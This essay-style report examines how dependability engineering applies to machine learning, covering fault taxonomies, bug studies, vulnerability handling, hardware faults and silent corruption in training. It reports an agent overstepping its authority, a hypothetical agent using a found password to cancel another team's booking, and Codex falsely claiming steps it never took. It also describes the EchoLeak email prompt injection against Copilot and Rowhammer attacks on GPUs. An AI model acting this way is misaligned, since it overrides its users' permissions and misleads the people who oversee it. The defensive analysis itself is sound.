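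Who is right depends on who has to do the analysis. A hospital that wants a language model to summarise patients' notes can list the hazards, such as a summary that leaves out an allergy, and should use the older methods even though the technology is new. But the company that trained the model also has to consider a stranger who asks it for help with a fraud, with no hospital or car maker in between to carry out a hazard analysis. Reading more of the older literature would not be enough in that case, because it has no tested procedure for judging such a model by itself.

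## What counts as a fault in a learned system, and how it is repaired

People can identify a failure only if they have some idea of what correct service would be. The drug pump's failure was easy to identify, even without a written rule for midnight, because every nurse knew the pump should stop at 100 millilitres. An engineer could then trace the failure back to the faulty subtraction.

People often turn to machine learning because they can't supply such a rule. Kuwajima and colleagues, who used automated driving as their example, found that learned models lack both a requirements specification, which describes what a component should do, and a design specification, which describes how. Developers instead have a set of examples labelled with the right answers.

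Training examples can fit more than one rule. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, developers trained models to detect the disease in chest scans. According to *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023), the scans without Covid came from a common dataset of children's scans, so the models learned to tell adults from children. Such a model could classify every training example correctly and still report a healthy adult as infected. The examples fitted "has Covid" and "is an adult" equally well, and only someone who knew the model's purpose could say which rule was wrong.

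The fault-error-failure chain still applies in this case because a doctor can say whether a given patient had Covid. The fault was the choice of comparison scans.

### A classifier that is right 99 times in 100

Suppose a post office uses a neural network to read handwritten postcodes. The network reads 99 out of 100 correctly, and the hundredth letter goes to the wrong town. The person waiting for that letter can reasonably call this a failure. The post office, which paid for 99% accuracy, can reply that the network is working as promised. Both are right, because the 2004 taxonomy allows a dependable system some failures.

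A single wrong answer cannot violate a requirement on the error rate. A machine with a true error rate of exactly 1% will misread at least two of the next hundred letters about a quarter of the time, so two misreadings are weak evidence that anything has changed. The rate also applies only to the kind of mail the post office measured it on. A sender who knows which handwriting the machine misreads can cause 100 errors with 100 letters, even though the machine's weights have not changed.

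Finding the fault is harder, because changing any one of several things might have sent the letter to the right town. Suppose the misread postcode contained a 7 with a bar through it, as many people in continental Europe write it. The training data may have contained too few barred sevens, or someone may have labelled them wrongly. The network may be too small, or the program that shrinks the images may blur thin strokes. A manager may have decided that nobody needed to check low-confidence readings.

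Somebody therefore has to judge which of them was the fault. The usual test is to change one thing, retrain and see what happens. If adding 500 more barred sevens to the training data corrects this misreading and others like it, engineers have good grounds for calling the missing examples the fault. If the digit is so smudged that two human sorters read it differently, the machine may have no fault.

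### Machine learning as requirements engineering

Christian Kästner, a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2020 that a wrong prediction is not a bug in the usual sense. He compared machine learning to requirements engineering, which means finding out what people need from a system and turning that into a specification. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a program meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification describes what people need. In Kästner's view, training resembles a series of interviews because it derives general rules from particular cases. The trained model is the resulting specification, and the code that runs it usually implements it correctly. *SE4AI Requirements and Risks*, a set of seminar slides by El-Soufi and Fleischmann (2020), also calls the model "just a Specification". It adds that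 if the implementation is correct but the result is wrong, the model may be the wrong one.

The Covid detectors fit this account well because they ran correctly but had learned to do the wrong thing. Kästner's comparison also gives engineers a useful alternative to searching for a defective line of code. They can ask whose cases are missing, as they would if a colleague had interviewed only children's doctors.

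But people can normally read a specification and argue about it. A doctor would immediately cross out the written rule "report every adult as infected", whereas nobody can find that rule among millions of weights. Some training failures also look much more like programming errors than like a misunderstanding of what people need. If a programmer makes the training steps so large that the network never fits its examples, the fault is in the step size, not the examples. The comparison with a specification works best for models that have learned their examples well.

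Ordinary software is often poorly specified too. *Software Security Analysis in 2030 and Beyond* (Böhme, Bodden and colleagues, 2024) reports that few programmers have adopted written specifications, and that for formally verified systems the specification is often longer than the code. Testers manage without a specification partly because some behaviour, such as writing to memory outside the allocated space, is wrong in any program. A learned model's errors are rarely so easy to recognise, since a wrong postcode looks just like a right one. Engineers also still need a systematic process for working out the requirements of machine learning systems, according to *From Failure to Alignment* (2026).

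### Faults in deep-learning projects

Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, collected the mistakes that developers actually make. They found 564 projects on GitHub that used TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch, the most popular toolkits for building neural networks, and sampled those with the most reported problems. They also took questions about the toolkits from Stack Overflow, where programmers ask each other for help. After labelling 1,059 reports, code changes and discussions, they interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners. This gave them 375 faults specific to deep learning, in five groups:

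| Group | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The data, their preparation or the training settings | Too few examples, or wrong labels |
| Model | The structure of the network | Too many layers |
| Tensors and inputs | The shape or format of the arrays of numbers | A 5 × 5 array where the network needs 5 × 10 |
| GPU usage | The use of graphics processors | A reference to the wrong processor |
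| API | Calls to the toolkit | A missing call |

Ordinary bugs far outnumbered all of these in the projects' own records. When Humbatova and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen fixes, 97 had nothing to do with deep learning. They then kept only items that contained at least one of 105 words that suggest deep learning, such as "layer", but just 149 of the 1,059 items they labelled described a fault specific to deep learning. This is good evidence for the view that machine learning is software.

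The mix of faults in the interviews differed from that in the written records. A shortage of training data came up 14 times in the interviews and never in the records. Wrong labels came up 12 times in the interviews and once in the records, while arrays of the wrong shape came up five times in the interviews and 21 times in the records. Humbatova and colleagues explain that developers can't usually solve a training problem by posting a question or opening a bug report. Someone who counts only bug reports will therefore miss many faults in data and training.

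These are counts of mentions, so they do not measure how often each fault causes a failure. Most of the interviewees were personal contacts of the research team. But 21 other developers checked the result, and 13 of the 15 categories they were asked about had each been encountered by at least half of them. Researchers still use the scheme, for instance in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025).

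A coding bug and a training fault can be hard to tell apart from outside. One interviewee's program loaded its data with the dimensions in the wrong order but still ran. A careful reader of the code could have found that mistake, but not the missing barred sevens, because the code that trains the postcode reader is correct. Another interviewee found that changing the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, by a factor of 10 or 100 could change accuracy by up to 10% to 15%. A poor learning rate is a fault in the dependability sense only if it makes the service worse than its users can accept.

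### Faults in agents

Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, examined 385 faults sampled from 13,602 bug reports and code changes in 40 open-source projects. Their counts suggest that agents' failures resemble those of traditional software, although the researchers write that the two "differ fundamentally". Their published totals for four groups add up to 370 faults. The largest group, infrastructure, has 155 and includes incompatible library versions and poor error handling. Even the reasoning and control group includes a configuration with the wrong file paths.

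Shah and colleagues' selection favours such faults because they used only closed reports and accepted code changes. A developer can close a report about an outdated library within a day, while a complaint that the model ignores its instructions may stay open for months. They also surveyed 145 practitioners. About 84% said the scheme covered the faults they had encountered, but some wanted more on failures of meaning and on coordination between agents.

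Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, looked for failures that involve both the model and the harness, the surrounding program that passes the model's requests to tools. They read 3,037 actively discussed reports about OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini-CLI and two frameworks for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI. In 255 of them (8.4%), the failure depended on a particular response from the model and on what the harness did with it. In 108 of the 255, no crash or warning revealed that anything was wrong. Codex told one user that it had started a program, opened the browser's developer tools and inspected the network traffic, but Codex had no access to those tools and the harness had no record of these steps.

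Some of these faults are easy to locate. Gemini-CLI's model once described a code change in a sentence that had backticks around names from the code, as programmers usually write them. The harness passed the sentence to the command line, which runs text in backticks as a command, and the marked words disappeared. The model's sentence was fine, so the fault was in the harness, and programmers have known for decades how to prevent this kind of fault.

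In another case, Codex overwrote a user's changes to a file without asking. The user suggested that the harness compare versions of the file before applying an edit. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level". The user and the developer agreed that Codex had failed but blamed different faults.

Developers accepted a change to the harness in 62 of the 255 cases and blamed the model in 39. They joined the discussion without settling where the repair belonged in 116, and did not respond in 38. Their response depended heavily on the type of failure. When the model gave a tool unusable values, developers changed the harness in 22 cases and blamed the model in five. When it ignored its instructions, they changed the harness in 11 and blamed the model in 22. This is probably because a program can check whether a file path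 exists, but has no simple way to check whether a model has followed instructions written in English. The instructions themselves may also be at fault, since *When Agents Fail* (2026) lists missing context and unclear instructions in prompts among the causes of agent bugs.

### From report to patch

Security engineers have a routine for flaws in released software. Someone reports the flaw, an authorised organisation gives it a CVE identifier, analysts score its severity, the maker issues a patch, and customers install the patch and check that it worked. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* examines this routine using two hypothetical CVE entries. One is for gradient descent, a training method that repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its error, because attackers can craft inputs that fool classifiers trained this way. The other is for two published vision models that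 fail to detect a person wearing a T-shirt with a certain pattern.

The maker of a web server usually hears about a flaw before the public does, so it has time to prepare a patch. Nobody owns gradient descent or keeps a list of the products that depend on it, so a report of a flaw has no obvious recipient, and machine-learning researchers tend to publish attacks without warning anyone. Their reports can also be hard to act on. *Securing AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that published attacks often ignore practical obstacles such as changing light and redundant sensors.

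*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. It would include standard report forms, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a way to send each report to every company the flaw may affect, since the same prompt can defeat models from several companies. The paper counts both security holes and harmful behaviour that involves no attacker as flaws, so users could report either.

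Assigning CVE identifiers to learned systems is also difficult. Under CVE's rules, a shared method gets a single entry if there is no secure way to use it. Spring and colleagues concluded that gradient descent would qualify, though several of them and their fellow analysts preferred to list it as a general type of weakness. A trained model fits the rules better because it has a version, and CVE-2019-8760, a Face ID flaw that Apple fixed by "improving Face ID machine learning models", may be a precedent. But in 2020 an attacker could defeat any known model by understanding its defences, so every new release would have had an unresolved entry from the start.

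The usual severity score runs from 0 to 10 and assumes a reasonable worst case. For a classifier, that could be an attacker sending a misleading input over a network, without an account or anyone's help, to a model that is steering a car. That case scores 10.0 even if no confidential data leak. Nearly every classifier could end up in a car, so nearly all would score about the same, and a security team could not use the scores to decide what to fix first. Spring and colleagues suspected that the scoring system was the problem, since people already complained that it did not suit medical devices and robots.

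The routine fails most clearly at the patching step. Nobody knew how to remove either flaw, so the many organisations that require staff to promptly fix every flaw with a CVE identifier would have had to rely on measures outside the model. For example, a building's owner could counter the T-shirt by switching to infrared cameras, because a heat pattern is much harder to make than a printed one.

Checking the repair is also harder. A scanner can identify a web server's version as Apache 2.2.31, look up the known flaws in that version and later confirm that someone has updated it. It can rarely identify the model or training method behind a product. If the owner retrains the person detector on photographs of the T-shirt, a failed attack with the same shirt shows only that this pattern no longer works.

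The routine has worked better for products built on language models. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. The firm Aim Security found that an attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and leak internal data without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft gave the flaw the identifier CVE-2025-32711 and a severity score of 9.3, and repaired it on its own servers in 2025.

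Copilot has one maker, a known use and access to known kinds of data, so it was clear who should receive the report and how bad the consequences could be. But the entry covers only this route through Copilot, not the general weakness in language models that made it possible. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers had no old and new versions to compare.

### Patching and retraining

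Adding the date to the pump's subtraction changes very little except what happens after midnight, but retraining a model changes weights that many inputs share. For example, the delivery model from the first section, with w = 3, predicts 30 minutes for a delivery of 10 kilometres. Suppose one such delivery takes 40 minutes because of a steep hill, and the company retrains the model until it gets that delivery right. Now w is 4, and the prediction for a flat trip of 2 kilometres has risen from 6 minutes, which was correct, to 8. A programmer could instead have added a line that allows ten extra minutes for that address and leaves every other prediction unchanged.

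A large network has enough weights to learn about the hill without getting the flat trip wrong, but nobody can predict which other answers will change. A lower overall error rate can hide new mistakes. Suppose the old postcode reader misreads 100 of 10,000 test letters and the retrained one misreads 60. The retrained reader may have corrected 70 of the old mistakes and made 30 new ones, on letters the old reader read correctly.

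Code patches also break things, and a fixed set of test inputs can catch some of the damage from either a patch or retraining. But the pump's programmer can also look up every part of the program that uses the corrected number, which nobody can usefully do for a weight. Retraining, however, can repair more than the reported fault. Adding barred sevens to the training data may help with handwriting that nobody has complained about, while the extra line of code for one address helps only that address.

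Engineers can also repair the program around the model without changing the model. Chen and colleagues describe one change that rejects an undefined file path before a tool tries to open it, and another that removes an unwanted label the model puts in front of database queries. Engineers can test such patches like any others, but the patches help only with failures that somebody can describe in code.

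### Unauthorised actions that nobody intended

In 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which agents took actions that nobody had authorised or intended. IFIP WG 10.4 concluded that agents can fail in ways that traditional frameworks do not cover. A hypothetical case shows how much the 2004 taxonomy can cover.

An employee asks an AI agent to book the large meeting room for Friday, but another team has already booked it. The agent finds a manager's password in a shared document, logs in as the manager and cancels the other team's booking. It had no instructions for or against doing this.

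The failure is easy to recognise, although it depends on an unwritten rule, as it did with the pump. The employee wanted the room, but not by these means. The error, or wrong internal state, is harder to identify. The closest candidate is the plan to use the password, which is part of the text the agent has generated so far. There may be no corrupt numbers in memory, since the weights may produce exactly this text every time they run correctly.

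The taxonomy covers each likely fault. Whoever left the password in the document created a vulnerability without meaning any harm. If the developers' training rewarded finished tasks more reliably than permitted ones, that was a development fault, also non-malicious. Avižienis and colleagues also include a class for operators who deliberately break a procedure to deal with an unforeseen situation, without realising what damage this may do. They meant human operators, but the description fits the agent quite well.

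The labels cause difficulty when engineers use them to choose a defence. Engineers usually expect faults without malice, such as a memory error caused by a stray particle, to occur independently of where the defences are. They expect an intruder to look for the unguarded spot, so they restrict access and assume the worst case. The agent had no malice, yet it searched for a way around an obstacle and might well have tried another if the password had failed. An engineer who treated this as an accident and estimated the chance of typing the right password at random would have put the risk at practically zero.

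The taxonomy can therefore classify the causes, but its distinction between malicious and non-malicious faults is a poor guide to how to protect against agents. The company should defend itself as it would against an intruder, by removing the password from the document and giving the agent an account that can create bookings but not cancel them. These measures would have saved the other team's booking regardless of how the developers had trained the model. It is harder to be confident that the training fault has been repaired. If a retrained agent leaves the manager's password alone in a hundred tests, it may have learned not to use other people's passwords, or it may have learned only not to use the manager's.

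## Hardware faults in machine-learning systems

The correct internal state of a faulty chip is easy to define, unlike that of the meeting-room agent, because it is whatever the same chip would have computed without the fault. Engineers can run a program once with a fault and once without, and compare the results. If the older methods apply anywhere in machine learning, they should apply here. Pattabiraman, who gave the "old dragons" talk, co-wrote the papers reporting several of the main experiments.

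### How chips fail and what protection costs

A soft error is a wrong bit in an undamaged chip. Typically a high-energy particle, such as a neutron from cosmic rays, strikes a circuit and flips a bit, and the circuit works normally afterward. A permanent fault comes from a physical defect, such as wear or a manufacturing flaw. Some defects cause errors only at certain temperatures or under heavy load, so a chip can pass its tests and then fail in use.

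Many hardware faults have no effect that matters. Others trigger a correction, stop the program with an error message, or make the machine hang. The rest cause silent data corruption, in which the hardware produces a wrong result without signaling an error and the program keeps running with it.

Error-correcting codes protect stored numbers by adding extra bits calculated from the data. The usual kind can correct any single flipped bit in a word and detect any two. A 64-bit word needs eight extra bits, or 12.5% more memory, but a 16-bit word needs six, or 37.5%. The overhead is therefore low for main memory but high for small buffers that handle short numbers. These codes also can't detect or correct a wrong multiplication result.

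Duplicated execution also protects calculations. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* that detecting an error this way takes twice the computation, and correcting one by majority vote takes three times. If the fault is permanent, the second run must use a different circuit, because the same one may repeat the wrong answer.

Checkpoints, which are saved copies of a program's state, limit how much work a failure destroys. Suppose that saving takes s minutes, the program saves every T minutes, and the machine fails every M minutes on average. Saving uses about s/T of the machine's time. Each failure wastes half an interval on average, which costs another T/(2M). The total is smallest when

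T = √(2sM).

If saving a checkpoint takes one minute and the machine fails every three hours, the best interval between checkpoints is about 19 minutes, and saving checkpoints and redoing lost work take up about 10.5% of the time. This calculation assumes that someone notices each failure at once. If a chip silently corrupts the work for a whole day, the last 75 or so checkpoints may be corrupt.

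### One flipped bit in a weight

A computer stores a 32-bit floating-point number as one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. If the exponent bits spell the number e and the fraction bits a fraction f, the value is normally

±(1 + f) × 2ᵉ⁻¹²⁷.

A weight of 0.5 has f = 0 and e = 126. Flipping the lowest fraction bit adds 2⁻²⁴ to the weight, or about 0.00000006. The exponent, 126, is 01111110 in binary. Flipping its highest bit gives 11111110, which is 254, and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

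The other 30 flips are much milder. Flipping the sign bit turns the weight into −0.5, flipping the highest fraction bit turns it into 0.75, and flipping any of the remaining exponent bits gives a value between almost zero and 1. So only one of the 32 possible flips, that of the highest exponent bit, produces a number that could not be an ordinary weight. That bit is 0 in any number smaller than 2 in size, so most weights are vulnerable to the same flip.

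Suppose a neuron adds 0.5 × 0.8 and 0.3 × 0.4 to get 0.52. Flipping the lowest bit of the first weight changes the sum in the eighth decimal place. The network will almost certainly give the same answer, because a score that close to 0.52 is still higher than a score of 0.3. If the highest exponent bit flips instead, the sum becomes about 1.4 × 10³⁸, which is far larger than everything the next layer adds to it.

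This suggests a form of protection that needs only one comparison per value. If the neuron's sum has never exceeded 20 on normal inputs, the program can replace any larger value with 20, without needing the correct value. The result is still wrong, but the later layers may be able to tolerate an error of about 19.5.

### Experiments on image networks, 2017 to 2021

In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) tested how often a flipped bit changes a neural network's answer. They studied accelerators, chips designed for the multiplications and additions that neural networks need. They had no access to the circuit designs, so they modified a simulator and matched its lines of code to hardware components. They injected 3,000 random faults into each component, one per run, using four image-recognition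 networks and six number formats. They counted a run as corrupted if the network's top answer changed, as in one case where it changed from a truck to a bird.

In the floating-point formats, only flips in the high exponent bits were likely to change the answer, and flips from 0 to 1 did more harm than flips from 1 to 0. Many of the other faults disappeared inside the network, because some layers set every negative number to zero and others keep only the largest number in each group, which often overwrites or discards a wrong value. In AlexNet, one of the four networks, this removed about 84% of the faults before the last layer.

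The number format mattered even more than the network. Faults changed AlexNet's top answer in 7.19% of runs with a 32-bit format that can represent numbers up to about two million, and 240 times less often with a 32-bit format that has a maximum of 32. Li and colleagues recommend formats with just enough range for the network. But the values in AlexNet's first layer normally run from about −692 to 663, so a format with a maximum of 32 also cuts off legitimate values.

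To turn these percentages into failure rates, they multiplied three numbers: how often particles flip a bit in each megabit of memory, the size of the component, and the probability that a flip changes the answer. For the main buffer of an accelerator called Eyeriss, scaled up to a newer manufacturing process, this gives

20.49 × 6.125 × 69.7% ≈ 87

failures per billion hours with ConvNet, a small network that sorts images into ten categories. ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, requires fewer than 10 for the whole chip. With AlexNet, which has more layers, the probability is only 0.16% and the rate falls to 0.2. Whether the same buffer needs protection therefore depends on which network the chip runs.

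The paper also presents a detector that raises an alarm when a value falls more than 10% outside its normal range. It caught 92.5% of the harmful faults. The paper reports a precision of about 90%, but defines precision as the share of all injected faults that did not cause a false alarm. If 30 of 3,000 faults were harmful, the detector would catch about 28 of them and also flag about 294 harmless ones. These false alarms are less of a problem than their number suggests, because they only happen after a real fault, and real faults are rare.

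Random fault injection estimates how often faults do harm, but it can miss many of the critical bits, which are the ones where a fault does harm. *BinFI* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses a binary search to find them faster. In most of a network's operations, a larger error in the input causes a larger error in the output. If flipping a bit in the middle of a number changes the answer, flipping a higher bit will usually change it too, so the search can rule out the higher half and move on to the lower bits. In tests on eight machine-learning programs, the method found 99.56% of the critical bits with about 20% of the work of trying every bit.

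The next step was to correct errors as well as detect them. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020) write in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* that a self-driving car has about 33 milliseconds to process each camera image. One vision program of the time already took 25.5 milliseconds, so there wasn't enough time to run everything twice. Their tool, Ranger, runs a network on about 20% of its training data, records the largest and smallest values in certain layers, and adds limits that keep later values within that range. In one test, a fault changed a steering angle from 156.58° to −46.47°. With the limits, the angle was 156.91° despite the fault.

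Tests of Ranger covered eight networks, with 3,000 to 5,000 injected faults for each. In the six that classify images, the share of faults that changed the answer fell from 14.92% to 0.44%, with about 0.5% more computation and no loss of accuracy. Ranger's limits on values inside the network rarely interfered with normal operation; in one network, only 5 of 50,000 new images produced values beyond them. Ranger worked less well on one of the two steering networks because that network's last step magnified small errors. The failure rate there fell only from 20.42% to 7.35%.

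The researchers tested only ten inputs per network and no faults in the last layer, where clamping does not help. They also assumed that codes protected the memory, that the control circuits worked, and that each run had at most one fault, usually a single flipped bit.

In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues (2025) look back on their 2017 experiments. They write that people had believed neural networks to be largely resilient to soft errors, and that their work showed this was not necessarily true. Yet they also call image networks "naturally highly resilient" and list estimates from their own and later studies, in which roughly 0.1% to 1.6% of faults reached the output. These findings are compatible because even a small share of faults may be too many for a standard that allows fewer than ten failures in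 a billion hours. The estimates are far below Ranger's 14.92%, so the rate depends heavily on which faults researchers inject and in which number format.

### Silent corruption in the training of language models

These experiments all concerned inference, reasonably, because developers train a network once and then use it many times. Training a large language model can occupy thousands of chips for months, so reliability became a problem in training too. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's figures for Llama 3, a model with 405 billion weights trained on 16,000 graphics processors (GPUs). Silent data corruption caused six unplanned interruptions in 54 days. Tung and colleagues put this at 1.4% of all unexpected interruptions, which implies a little over 400 in total, or about one every three hours. Google estimated that silent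 corruption affected the training of its Gemini models every week or two.

Checkpoints deal well with most of these interruptions because the failures stop the job and are therefore noticed. The six corruption cases are harder to interpret because they are only the ones somebody noticed, and nobody knows how many others there were.

Ma and colleagues studied the effects of unnoticed corruption on 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on the same data on both. They had confirmed that healthy machines gave exactly the same results, so any difference came from the faulty hardware. This is better evidence than a simulation because the faults were real.

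For the first measurement, the researchers copied the healthy machine's weights to the faulty one after every step so that errors could not build up. Even on the worst machine, the error in the gradient (the slopes the training program uses to change each weight) was never more than 5.1% of the gradient's size. When they then let errors accumulate, the faulty machines' weights drifted away from the healthy ones, but the training loss, the measure of error that developers watch during training, stayed almost identical. One machine made no errors for about 450 steps and then began to drift.

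They also used the machines to fine-tune an existing language model, training it further for particular tasks. Most of the resulting models were about as accurate as those from the healthy machine, and their answers differed no more than if the team had shuffled the training data differently. But on one reading-comprehension task, one machine produced a model that got every question wrong, while the healthy machine's model scored about 91%. The loss had jumped near the end of training, too late for further training to repair the damage. Two other machines had similar jumps earlier, and their models recovered.

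In a real run, many machines would share the work and average their gradients, so a small error on one machine would have less effect. Averaging does not protect against an error in the highest exponent bit, though. If one of 1,000 machines contributes a value of 10³⁸, the average is still about 10³⁵.

### Finding the corruption

Most of the work in training is multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), and engineers can check this with less computation than duplication requires. Suppose a chip multiplies a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the column (5, 6) and gets 17 and 39. To check these results, it adds up the matrix's columns to get 4 and 6, multiplies these by 5 and 6, and adds the products to get 20 + 36 = 56. The two results also add up to 56, and if one of them were wrong, the sums would differ.

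Ma and colleagues tried checksums of this kind on their faulty machines and found that they did not detect the errors reliably. Rounding is probably one reason. Adding thousands of floating-point numbers in two different ways rarely gives exactly the same result, so the check has to allow a small difference and can miss a small corruption. Ma and colleagues concluded that repeating part of the computation may be the best way to detect silent corruption. One option is to have a spare machine repeat the work of a different machine at each step.

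Other researchers accept small errors and try to catch only the harmful ones. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) injected faults while training models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. When they detected a suspicious update to the weights, they repeated the most recent training step. This limited the damage effectively and requires much less recomputation than going back to a checkpoint.

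But a developer who watches only for jumps in the training loss can miss the faults that do the most lasting damage. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected faults into different parts of two small language models during training. Faults in most parts made the loss jump, but later training steps gradually repaired the damage. Faults in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine how much attention each token gives to the others, hardly changed the loss at first but left the largest deviations at the end.

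They therefore calculate the queries and keys twice and only monitor the other parts of that calculation. They protect the gradients by scaling them, which works because of the number format. Flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 enlarges a number, while flipping it from 1 to 0 shrinks it, and a shrunken gradient does little harm. For example, the exponent bits of 0.001 are 01110101, and flipping the second 0 from the left multiplies the number by 256. If the program first multiplies every gradient by 1,024, this one becomes 1.024, with exponent bits 01111111. Flipping any of the lower seven bits then shrinks it, and flipping the highest bit produces a special code for "not a number", which a program can easily check for.

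The complete scheme increased the running time of two models, with about 0.6 billion and 1 billion weights, by 1.65% to 6.76%, and kept training close to a fault-free run. The tests were severe, and in the experiments on the small models, Xia and colleagues corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time in 1% of training steps. However, all the faults were transient. A chip with a permanent defect might compute the same wrong queries twice and pass the check.

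Less is known about how hardware faults affect language models in use. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) describes injecting several patterns of fault at different stages of inference and reports that resilience depends on the task, which makes it hard to apply a result from one use to another. Unlike an image classifier, which processes each photograph separately, a language model takes its own earlier output as input, so a wrong digit early in a written calculation can make everything after it wrong.

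### Faults that are more realistic than a single flip

Most of these experiments rest on assumptions about how a faulty chip changes the numbers it computes. Tung and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, checked those assumptions on a detailed simulation of one of the company's data-centre GPUs. They fixed individual signals inside the simulated chip at 0 or 1, as a permanent defect might, and ran 63 small test programs, which took more than three million hours of simulator time.

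The corrupted numbers were quite different from the weight of 1.7 × 10³⁸. About half had become zero, often because a fault in the control circuits had prevented a calculation. Only about 1% were infinite or "not a number", the values that software usually checks for. Of the numbers with flipped bits, fewer than 40% had just one wrong bit, and the exponent bits were the least likely to be wrong.

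This weakens the case for clamping as protection against permanent faults. A zero is almost always within the normal range, so clamping leaves it unchanged. One missing value may be harmless, but control faults often corrupted 20% to 75% of the output of one of the GPU's processing blocks. The test programs were simple operations rather than neural networks, so the study does not show how a model would respond. It also does not refute Ranger's results, which concerned soft errors.

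In the GPU simulation, crashes and hangs were slightly more common than silent corruption, with 28,000 cases against 25,000. But researchers have mostly studied silent corruption and neglected crashes, hangs and control circuits, according to a review of 139 papers on neural-network reliability cited in *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026). A data centre can restart a job that hangs, but a car cannot wait for a restart while it is steering round a bend.

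Engineers can also expose a real chip to a particle beam. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) explains that this reproduces real conditions better than a simulation but shows little about how a fault spreads, because few signals inside the chip are observable. The paper also cites earlier work that found two commercial accelerators, one from Intel and one from Google, suitable only for short missions in low Earth orbit.

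Google has since tested one of its larger accelerators, a TPU, for possible use in space. The engineers put it in a proton beam while it ran memory tests, calculations and a complete workload like a language model's, according to *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025). They irradiated the chip from below so that its main heatsink would not block the beam.

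Results from such tests are hard to generalise. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (2026) covers one small network on one type of board, with a fixed set of ten images. Its researchers warn that their failure rates apply only to that set-up. They could not trace how faults spread inside the chip, and the wider of their two beams also hit other parts of the board, so they could not tell which component caused the extra failures.

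### When someone flips the bits on purpose

Memory stores each bit as a small electric charge. If a program reads the same rows of memory cells enough times in quick succession, charge in neighbouring rows can leak and bits there can flip. Attackers use this effect, called Rowhammer, to change data they have no permission to write. The operating system's access checks do not prevent this, because the attackers read only their own memory.

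*GPUHammer* (2025) describes the first such attack on NVIDIA GPUs with a common type of graphics memory. The researchers worked out how the memory chips arrange their rows, then used the GPU's parallelism to read them quickly enough to flip bits. These errors reduced the accuracy of machine-learning models by up to 80%.

The result is the same kind of error that a cosmic ray might cause, much as in the taxonomy's example of the hairdryer, but the probabilities differ. If a random particle hits the weight of 0.5, the chance that it flips the highest exponent bit is 1 in 32. An attacker who can steer the flips will aim for that bit, so the average harm from random faults doesn't predict the harm from an attack well. Engineers can use a list of critical bits, like the one that BinFI produces, to decide what to protect, but an attacker could also use it to choose targets.

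Some defences work against both accidental faults and deliberate attacks. Error-correcting memory can correct a single flipped bit whatever the cause, though an attacker may be able to flip several in the same word. Li and colleagues list two other software techniques alongside Ranger, one against permanent faults and one against Rowhammer. An attacker who knows Ranger's limits on values can look for changes that stay within them. Turning 0.5 into −0.5 would pass any check on magnitude, and a few dozen well-chosen changes of this kind might do as much damage as one enormous value.

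### What learned models add

The older field supplied nearly all the methods in these experiments, including fault models, fault injection, checksums and checkpoints. Li and colleagues adapted their range detector from earlier detectors for ordinary programs. They also cite 1990s studies of hardware faults in neural networks, though those networks were far smaller. Even the dispute over single-bit faults is inherited, since engineers of ordinary chips also have to decide how closely an injected fault must resemble a real one.

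Researchers had to change the definition of a failure. In most programs, any difference from the fault-free output counts as corruption, but a classifier's confidence can change slightly without affecting its answer. Plain duplication, which reports every difference, would therefore raise many alarms about faults that don't change the answer.

Ranger's limits on values are also less certain than those in conventional engineering. The power station's engineers could reject a reading above 400 °C because they knew the physics of the coolant. Ranger's limits are the extremes that a network reached on a sample of its training data, so their reliability depends on how representative that sample is.

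The older methods help least with training. An engineer who solves a large set of equations on a faulty machine can check the answer by substituting it back into the equations. A language model's weights can't be checked this way, because nobody knows what the right weights are and many different sets would do equally well. The only way to find out whether silent corruption has changed them is to retrain the model on healthy machines, and even then a difference in the weights does not show that the model is any worse.

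## Attacks on learned models and their precedents in older security

Random hardware faults usually do a neural network little harm, but an attacker looks for the harmful cases. In evasion, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model gives the wrong answer. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, and poisoning is one way to plant it. Security engineers and theorists had dealt with something like each of these attacks before deep learning.

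### Evasion

An evader leaves the model's weights alone and changes the input to increase the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. If f is the model, x an input, y its correct label, L the loss and δ the change to the input, the worst case over small changes is

max L(f(x + δ), y), taken over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

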